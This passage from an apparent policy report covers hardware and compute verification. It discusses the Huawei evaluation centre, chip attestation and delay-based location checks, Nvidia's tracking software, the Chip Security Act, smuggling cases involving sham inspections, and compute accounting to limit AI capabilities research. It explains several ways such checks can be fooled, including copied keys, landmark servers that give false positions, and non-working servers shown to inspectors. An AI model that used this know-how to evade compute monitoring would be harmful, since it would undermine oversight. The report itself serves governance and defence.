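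In July 2018 the board told the National Security Adviser that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment. ISPreview's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018) quotes the board as saying that the risks were not due to the centre's staffing or capabilities. According to the Jersey Evening Post, Huawei said it was grateful for the feedback and committed to dealing with the problems.

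The next year's findings were harsher and more specific. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security library, in four versions. A later release had only six full copies but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating from 2006. The centre also found places where programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

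Huawei had rejected some of this criticism when the centre made it in a 2016 report on the company's poor management of its code and build systems. Later work by the centre and the NCSC showed that the problems were real and affected all of Huawei's product lines. Huawei eventually accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board welcomed the money but said Huawei had yet to specify what it would pay for.

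In 2019 the centre discovered critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei repaired them but introduced another major fault in the process, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code. The centre normally told Huawei, the operators and the NCSC about a problem at the same time. But according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw while British operators protected themselves, and it did so once that year.

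Huawei's public response was again conciliatory. A spokesperson called the review rigorous and said that all vendors should face an equally robust benchmark, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. That was a reasonable point, because the centre found that Huawei's engineering was poor but could not show that it was worse than competitors', whose source code it did not review. The NCSC also said in 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

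By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. A very large number of circuit boards had been running an outdated operating system. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced about half of them, another 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life, and a quarter still had to be dealt with. The oversight board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

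### Whether the supplier's money mattered

The centre shows that a monitor can be funded by a supplier and still repeatedly publish adverse findings. It even withheld information from the company that employed its staff. Its record is much better than that of the consultants who softened their reports for New York banks.

The difference is probably who held power over the centre. A bank could hire another consultant for its next contract, but Huawei could not choose a more lenient centre, because the government tied the presence of Huawei's equipment in British networks to an NCSC-approved plan that included the centre's work. Closing the centre would have put Huawei's British business at risk. The centre's staff also needed government-sponsored clearances. In terms of the condition q × L > b, they gave up little by reporting honestly, while losing the government's trust could have ended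 their careers at the centre. Like the results from Gujarat and the laboratory, this suggests that paying a monitor does less harm than controlling it.

Huawei still had some influence over the centre, which depended on it for hardware and code. In 2020, deliveries for six of the centre's nine hardware requests arrived late, though the board was satisfied that this did not affect the centre's work. Huawei had also given the centre's managing director authority over money and staff in a letter that expired that December, and it was late in renewing the letter. More seriously, a contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board objected and recorded that Huawei understood the board's position.

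The audits of independence also call for some caution. Ernst & Young carried out all seven, and in the factory inspections that Short and colleagues studied, auditors who had inspected a factory before tended to find slightly fewer problems. The board had agreed that the auditors would not give an opinion on whether the overall arrangement was appropriate.

Nobody knows how the centre would have handled a worse discovery. It reported careless programming, which Huawei could promise to repair. Evidence of a deliberate hidden function would have threatened Huawei's business worldwide and put much more pressure on everyone involved. The public also could not judge the centre's coverage, because the government declined to say which equipment the centre had evaluated. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it said this information was commercially sensitive.

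Adverse findings also did not lead directly to action. The 2018 report describes an operator that had deployed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, and had not yet moved to a version the centre could evaluate. In July 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, but new American sanctions prompted the decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei's Involvement in Telecoms Networks* quotes Huawei as blaming political pressure and calling for decisions based on facts.

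The public reports stopped, reportedly because of a government decision. The board's last known public report came out in June 2021. Nearly two years later, City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible for telecoms, had decided to withhold the next one. The department concerned did not comment, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. Both outlets reported that the centre was still working in Banbury, but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the annual reports.

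Britain may become even less open about suppliers it distrusts. In August 2026 the government proposed powers to bar a technology supplier from critical sectors without publicly naming it, as Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*.

### Why a chip is harder to check than software

American sanctions also exposed a limit to what the centre could inspect. In 2019 Huawei began replacing American components with parts from elsewhere. The centre expected to need much more effort and hardware expertise to be as confident in the new products as in the old ones, and warned that it might have to examine fewer products. In 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared that neither it nor the centre could provide enough assurance about them.

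A chip's design is something like source code, and its manufacture is something like a build. Comparing the finished chip with its design is much harder than comparing two files. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, more than ten million times as many as the 6502 processor. Examining its layers closely enough to see every transistor generally destroys the chip, so an inspector learns about one sample and has to infer that the others are the same.

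Testing a chip cannot rule out a hidden function, because the function can stay inactive until it receives a particular signal. If the signal is a secret 128-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways to check chips during design and manufacture. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, they concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Chip designers buy blocks of circuitry from other companies, and one of these could contain a hidden function. Somebody at the factory could alter the chemical impurities that make a transistor work, which would change its behaviour but not its visible shape, or put a different piece of silicon into the finished package.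 Software updates cannot remove any of these changes.

Because of this difficulty, Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that each side in an agreement between rival states should distrust every digital chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. He describes proving that an advanced chip is free of such tampering as an unsolved problem. He also points out that an attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and then use only the methods that work reliably. His paper is a working draft that invites corrections, but it agrees with the survey on this point.

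The rule would be excessive for many ordinary audits. Larkfield buys its chips from a manufacturer and probably could not alter the silicon. It could far more easily change the logging software or mislabel its jobs. The survey's conclusion is also about single techniques, so a combination of open designs, supervised factories and random dismantling might provide more assurance than any one of them. But random dismantling depends on examiners detecting any alterations, and their chance of spotting a skilled one in an advanced chip may be closer to the 1 per cent in the warhead example than to certainty.

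Attestation does not solve this problem, because the signature comes from the same chip that the monitor is unsure it can trust. A monitor could use old, simple chips for a few critical tasks, such as comparing two hashes, but not for repeating the work of a modern AI model. Some designers of verification systems therefore try to avoid needing a chip that both sides must trust.

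## Chip makers that verify where their own chips go

American companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell their most advanced AI chips to buyers in China. Smugglers avoid this rule by buying the chips elsewhere. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), as saying that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country, such as Malaysia, and then sends them on to China.

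A chip maker is in a good position to notice when its chips are smuggled. It knows how many it made and who bought them, and it can build in a way to recognise each one later. But it earns money from every sale, including sales to smugglers. Nvidia therefore has a different conflict of interest from Huawei, which paid for the examination of its own equipment but couldn't control the verdict. When Nvidia checks its customers, it designs the check, supplies the software and has a say in what the government hears about the results.

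### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation relies on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The *private key* is secret and produces signatures. Anyone can use the matching *public key* to check a signature, but not to forge one.

1. During manufacture, the maker places a different private key inside each chip, where ordinary software cannot read it.
2. The maker issues a certificate, a small file stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular serial number. The maker signs the certificate with a key of its own.
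3. When a monitor wants to check the chip, it sends a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature. It can also sign a hash of the software it is running.
5. The monitor checks the chip's signature against the public key in the certificate, and then checks the certificate against the maker's public key.

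The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer. A photograph of a chip or a list of serial numbers could date from last year, but a correct signature on a new number shows that something holding the private key is working now.

The monitor accepts the chip's signature because of the certificate, and accepts the certificate because the maker signed it. Nobody vouches for the maker, which makes the maker the root of trust. A maker that had kept a copy of the chip's private key could answer the monitor's challenges with valid signatures while the chip was switched off or in another country. It could also certify a key that belonged to no chip, and the monitor would accept that key's signatures too. A thief who stole the maker's signing key could do this without the maker's knowledge.

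Relying on a chip maker to verify its own chips is a minor worry for a company such as Larkfield that wants to know whether its chips are genuine, because Nvidia would gain little by deceiving it. It is a more serious worry under export controls, which the maker itself must obey.

### Measuring distance with a signal

A chip cannot simply report its position by GPS. The signals are too weak to penetrate a data centre's walls, and they are easy to fake. The main alternative combines attestation with a stopwatch. A *landmark server*, a computer at a known location, sends a challenge to the chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

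distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling in both directions. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in ordinary optical fibre. Using the higher speed is safer because the limit then holds for any kind of link.

Suppose a buyer says its chips are near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in that city receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. This rules out China. Shenzhen, for example, is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. But the check doesn't confirm that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 600 kilometres.

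The time the chip spends signing loosens the limit. If signing took 10 milliseconds, the total would be 14 milliseconds and the limit would grow to 2,100 kilometres, far enough to include the Chinese island of Hainan. The monitor could subtract the 10 milliseconds, but it would then be relying on a figure for signing speed that probably came from the chip's maker.

Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one might mean only that the network was busy, so the monitor can repeat the measurement and use the fastest result. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip might be smuggled, under repair or switched off.

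The method also locates the private key rather than the chip. If someone copied the key, the reply could come from another machine near the landmark. And the monitor has to trust whoever runs the landmark server, because a false position for the server gives a false position for every chip it measures.

Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle. Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Grunewald's colleagues estimate the necessary update to the chips' built-in software would cost perhaps less than $1 million. IAPS estimates that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The demonstration used servers that Google already rents out, so the real cost might be lower.

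### Where a chip is and what it is doing

A location check cannot show what a chip is computing or for whom. If Larkfield mislabelled its training hours, the check would still place every chip in the right building. Checking the work itself requires other methods, such as re-execution.

This matters for export controls because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued a rule to restrict such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide computing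 capacity above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 750 H100 chips) to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Knowing the location of every chip would not reveal a violation of this rule, because the chips would be where the supplier had said.

Location checks can provide more evidence about completeness if the monitor has the maker's sales records. If Nvidia sold 13,000 chips to Larkfield and only 10,000 respond, the monitor knows to ask about the other 3,000, which Larkfield's own records might have omitted.

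### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program called an agent on its servers. The agent sends data about the chips' health, use and configuration to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can view all its chips on a dashboard. The system estimates each chip's location from these data and from network delays.

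TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which smugglers have repeatedly been accused of sending to China. The earlier demonstration showed that the H100 can attest to its identity, so the missing attestation appears to be a limit of the software, not the chip.

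Accounts differ on how much Nvidia can see. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see when chips appear where they are not permitted. Both might be true if Nvidia's servers hold the data but its staff need a customer's consent to look at them. A regulator would want to know whether Nvidia needs that consent, because it can hardly report a suspicious location that it has no right to see.

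The software cannot disable a chip, and customers can read its source code. Jacobs also pointed out that smugglers could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

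Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small share of the total, since Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity alone was many times higher. The figure includes only chips whose owners agreed to enrol, and it does not show how many diverted chips the software has found.

Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that the announcement did not say when the requirement would begin, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* also found no stated penalties. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a neocloud that did not comply, which might worry the neocloud more than an inspection would. But Nvidia would then lose a customer, and so far nobody outside Nvidia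 can tell when it would refuse a sale.

The announcement also changed who supervises these checks inside Nvidia. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, while the head of security and a new vice-president for national security will report to Huang. According to Infobae, Reuters suggested that this could raise concerns about concentrating power in the chief executive. Huang will oversee both chip sales and the staff who look for diverted chips, although a board committee that Nvidia created on 17 November will also oversee compliance.

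### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would make some of this law. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of representatives led by Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification. A redraft that July extended the deadline to a year and allowed on-site audits as an alternative, according to a text from the House Rules Committee. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

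A later version, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding to the annual defence bill, shows how flexible the requirement has become. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad, so that it could reliably verify whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be any of the following:

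- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- delay-based location checks using a trusted landmark server
- another method that Commerce believes can show with significant confidence that the chips are not in a forbidden country

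The "attestations" in the bill are assurances from a company, not signatures from a chip. They count only if the American company certifies that it has continuous, secure control of the chips. Even so, this option would let a party with a stake in the result supply the evidence, and Commerce would decide how often to accept it.

Other provisions are stricter. Commerce could keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making, selling or distributing the chips. It could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, including when there are signs of tampering. For several years, Commerce would have to reassess the methods and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. This estimate is useful because a check that costs $50 to defeat will not protect a chip worth tens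 of thousands.

The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to the chips or anything that would seriously weaken their security. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Whether the industry can do it

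In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

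A former congressman, writing in Townhall, worries more about the effect on customers. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He fears that buyers who dislike tracked chips will turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite comparison is reasonable, but Huawei's shipments were within China, where American rules already keep out Nvidia's best products, so they are weak evidence about what a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would do.

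More recent evidence weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, notes that Nvidia itself described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop". It also objects that the industry wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before anyone could deploy it, when only deployment could provide that proof. In 2025, two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips.

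Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives took a different position in private, saying in effect during technical discussions that of course they could meet the bill's requirements. According to Infobae's summary of his account, Foster also said they never put this in writing. Nvidia neither confirmed the story nor responded to requests for comment. Foster is promoting the bill, so he has a reason to remember these conversations in a way that helps it. But Nvidia's announcement of 30 November supports him, since the company would be unlikely to impose a tool on its customers if it thought locating chips was impossible. It is fairer to call the technology untested than impossible, because neither Nvidia nor the government has published an independent test of Fleet Intelligence against someone trying to deceive it.

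The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. In July the Senate planned to include it and two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment in its version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Trump administration had given lawmakers comments on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

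If the Chip Security Act passes, it will help the government find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

### Spot checks and the Supermicro case

Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies that build them into servers, so it often learns who the final buyer is from a company that profited from the sale. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its products were reaching China, according to The Information. Nvidia then asked two server makers, Supermicro and Dell, to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia* cites The Information's report that five people or firms involved in smuggling said they had evaded Supermicro's recent inspections. Supermicro said it followed all American export rules and would investigate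 and act against unauthorised exports.

American prosecutors later charged people linked to Supermicro with organising the shipment to China of servers containing Nvidia chips. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the value of the servers at about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the deception included showing inspectors servers that did not work.

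The government has made a similar allegation in another case. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty, and prosecutors accused another man of helping to organise sham inspections to mislead American officials, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

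Attestation would have made non-working servers much less convincing, because a server that doesn't work cannot sign a random number sent by an inspector. An inspector who only counts machines can mistake a non-working server for a working one. The inspector would have to use a trusted computer to send the number and check the certificates.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to rely on a seller's own investigation of a large customer. Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes an October 2025 New York Times investigation into whether Megaspeed had made the chips available to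 Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. That September an American official visited the data centre of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and saw some of the chips still in their boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of the New York Times report. Officials suspected the chips might be bound for China but had no conclusive proof.

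In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments described in a joint statement in November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments did not announce charges against Megaspeed in that statement.

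In 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson said the company had confirmed that Megaspeed had its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese shareholders. The spokesperson also said Nvidia had found no evidence of chips going to China. In autumn 2026 Jensen Huang went further, saying "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one."

Even if Nvidia's count was accurate, a parts list and a visit could show only that the chips were present when they were counted, not who had been using them over the internet. Outsiders can't check the count unless Nvidia publishes its records or lets someone else repeat the work.

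Nvidia's conduct after the "no sell" decision is also in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, either from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed. If that is right, the government shares responsibility for what happened next. Commerce also never put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which would have legally restricted sales by every supplier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that the decision belonged to Commerce.

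RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), drawing partly on New York Times reporting, reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted Commerce investigators in August 2025 after they had declined a meeting. He told them that a senior Commerce official had led him to believe Nvidia could speak to them. The Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work. This sequence does not show that the contact caused the pause, and prosecutors may have had their own reasons for taking over. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. Still, a company that supplies sales records for an investigation of its own customer is both a witness and an interested party, and its private contacts with investigators will look bad even if they were proper.

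Jensen Huang's personal ties added another conflict of interest. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (the two are not related), who had led Megaspeed while it was buying the chips. He returned as chief executive eleven days later. These events give outsiders another reason to want someone else to count the chips, though they do not show that Nvidia miscounted any. Nvidia's board has opened an investigation.

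Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with export controls and will cooperate with the American authorities, and that Alice Huang no longer works there.

In the condition q × L > b, a customer that spends $2 billion makes b far larger than anything the auditors in Gujarat had at stake. L, the loss from exposure, could be larger still if Congress responded by restricting all of Nvidia's exports. But for several years, exposure depended mainly on a small number of officials who needed Nvidia's records.

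### China's suspicions about the H20

Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that Nvidia's chips might send too much information to the Americans. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether the H20 had back doors, hidden ways around a device's normal security. Transformer suggests that American proposals to track chips had added to these concerns.

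Nvidia replied that its products had no back doors that would allow remote access or control. It added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). But within days Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips that would make them easier to locate.

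A delay-based location check needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. It gives only a rough position and does not expose the data the chip is processing. Nvidia's denial and the American proposals can therefore both be sincere. But a Chinese buyer can't rule out a hidden function by testing the chip, and has to trust Nvidia that there isn't one. The Commerce Department similarly has to trust Nvidia that the chips are where they should be.

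The warhead inspections involved the same conflict between authentication and certification, except that here neither side built the device. Publishing the monitoring agent's code helps with certification because customers can see what the program collects, but it does not reveal what the chip's circuits or built-in software might do. The bill's limits on kill switches also only partly reassure foreign buyers, because they restrict what Commerce must demand, not what a manufacturer may choose to build.

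### Government visits and laboratory tests

An *end-use check* is a visit by government officials to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used for the declared purpose. Officials can interview staff and notice things that no signal would reveal, such as chips still in boxes or a nearly empty office. Officials' salaries don't depend on sales, so they have less reason than Nvidia to overlook a problem.

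BIS has too few staff. In April 2025 Michigan Public (2025) reported that staff shortages there were delaying new export controls, after an exodus of senior officials that February. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The work it lists is writing regulations, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but not visiting data centres.

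Officials also need help from the country they are visiting. Singaporean police took part in the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, but according to RedState, two people familiar with the case said that Washington gave Singapore limited help in tracing server shipments.

An independent laboratory could check a manufacturer's claims about a chip by measuring its performance, on which export limits partly depend. This has become more relevant since January 2026, when BIS began to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). A laboratory could also try to deceive Fleet Intelligence and report how difficult it was. But it would test only samples and could not track the other chips after their sale.

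| Check | What it can establish | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's software | The identity and rough location of every chip that answers, as often as anyone asks | The customer, who installs it, and the maker, who issues the certificates and handles the results |
| Government end-use check | Whether the chips are present on the day, and whether the business looks genuine | The host country, which must allow the visit, and often the maker, whose sales records show where to look |
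| Independent laboratory | Whether sample chips perform as declared, and how hard the location check is to deceive | Whoever selects the samples and appoints the laboratory |

These methods would work better together. BIS could choose chips at random from Nvidia's sales records, send the challenges from its own landmark servers, and visit the sites whose chips did not respond. A few officials could then cover far more chips than by inspecting data centres one by one. Nvidia would still be the root of trust for the certificates, but it would no longer decide which customers to check or what to report about them. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department enough authority to work this way, but would also let it instead accept a regular letter from a company confirming that all its chips are accounted for.

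## Auditing an AI company's own records of its compute

*Compute accounting* means comparing what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. The auditor counts the chips, calculates how much they could have computed, subtracts the company's declared uses after checking them, and assesses whether the remainder would have been enough for a forbidden activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre would keep a registry of its chips' work, let others check it, and then show that too few chip-hours were left for a violation.

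Larkfield can give a job any label it likes, but its 10,000 chips provide only 240,000 chip-hours a day.

### The hours left over

Larkfield's cluster provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that amounts to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the company's training limit of 10^25. A company with only 3,000 of the same chips could not reach the limit in the same period at that utilisation, even by training non-stop, so an auditor could clear it just by counting its chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest excluding small facilities in a similar way, but warn that several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. The auditor therefore has to count the company's chips at all its sites.

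Larkfield has too much computing capacity for the auditor to clear it by counting alone, so the auditor has to examine how it used its chip-hours. Larkfield declared 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and another 2.6 million chip-hours of training would put it over the limit. Suppose the auditor confirms 95 per cent of the hours that Larkfield declared as customer service but has no evidence about the idle hours.

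| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | What the auditor establishes | Unexplained hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.32 | All of it counts towards the limit | 0 |
| Serving customers | 15.12 | 95 per cent is genuine | 0.76 |
| Idle | 2.16 | Nothing | 2.16 |
| Total | 21.60 | | 2.92 |

The auditor has found nothing wrong but still cannot clear Larkfield, because the 2.92 million unexplained hours, if used for training, would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the uncertainty comes from the idle chips. If independent meters showed that the chips were switched off for half of the idle hours, the unexplained hours would fall to 1.84 million and Larkfield would pass.

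Some idle time is normal, and Dean and Larsen include in it spare chips kept ready for use, downtime, and new racks that have not started work. A large idle share is not necessarily suspicious even when computing power is scarce, because companies do leave expensive chips unused. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year. Yet according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*, internal documents reportedly showed that Elon Musk's AI business, xAI, used less than half of the available capacity at its Colossus data centre the previous year.

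The result also depends on the utilisation figure. At 60 per cent instead of 40, even 1.84 million unexplained hours would be enough to exceed the limit. A cautious auditor would therefore assume the highest rate the cluster could plausibly reach, not its average. Baker and colleagues list estimating that rate for a given job and cluster among the unsolved research problems.

### Operations that the chips repeat

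A run's compute can mean either the operations that the training method requires or the operations that the chips perform, so a run that a company declares at 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as many operations. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard them and have the chips recalculate them. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, a step takes four units of work instead of three. If hardware failures also force the company to redo an eighth of the run, the total is 4/3 × 9/8 = 1.5 times what it would be without the recalculation and failures.

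If an auditor measures 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the company declared only 10^25, the other 5 × 10^24 could all be repeated computation, or some of it could be another training run. The auditor should be able to tell from the training code whether the chips repeat forward passes, and from the log when the run restarted. Re-executing a short stretch of the run could then test whether a step takes as much work as the company claims. Baker and colleagues outline ways to do compute accounting when chips duplicate operations, but a rule also has to specify which operations count. Otherwise, a company could honestly count 9 × 10^24 FLOP by its own method and an auditor could honestly count 1.35 × 10^25 for the same work.

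### Dean and Larsen's proposal

Dean and Larsen would apply compute accounting to everything an AI company does. They aim to slow AI development by moving compute away from *capabilities research*, work that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

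The company would start by logging all its jobs and linking related ones. The entry for a research job would identify its code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any jobs or agents that the job itself started. An auditor could use these links to follow a chain of research that began when an employee gave an agent a task.

Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion rate can change the result. If a company uses 1,000 new chips for research and 2,000 H100s for customers, research takes 50 per cent of its compute when each new chip counts as two H100s, and 56 per cent when each counts as two and a half. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion rates.

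AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Any work that made models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define the boundary precisely, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot make its models much more capable with compute from the other internal categories.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company's results before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

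| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer conversations that feed back into training count towards the capabilities total, which falls from 66 per cent to 20.

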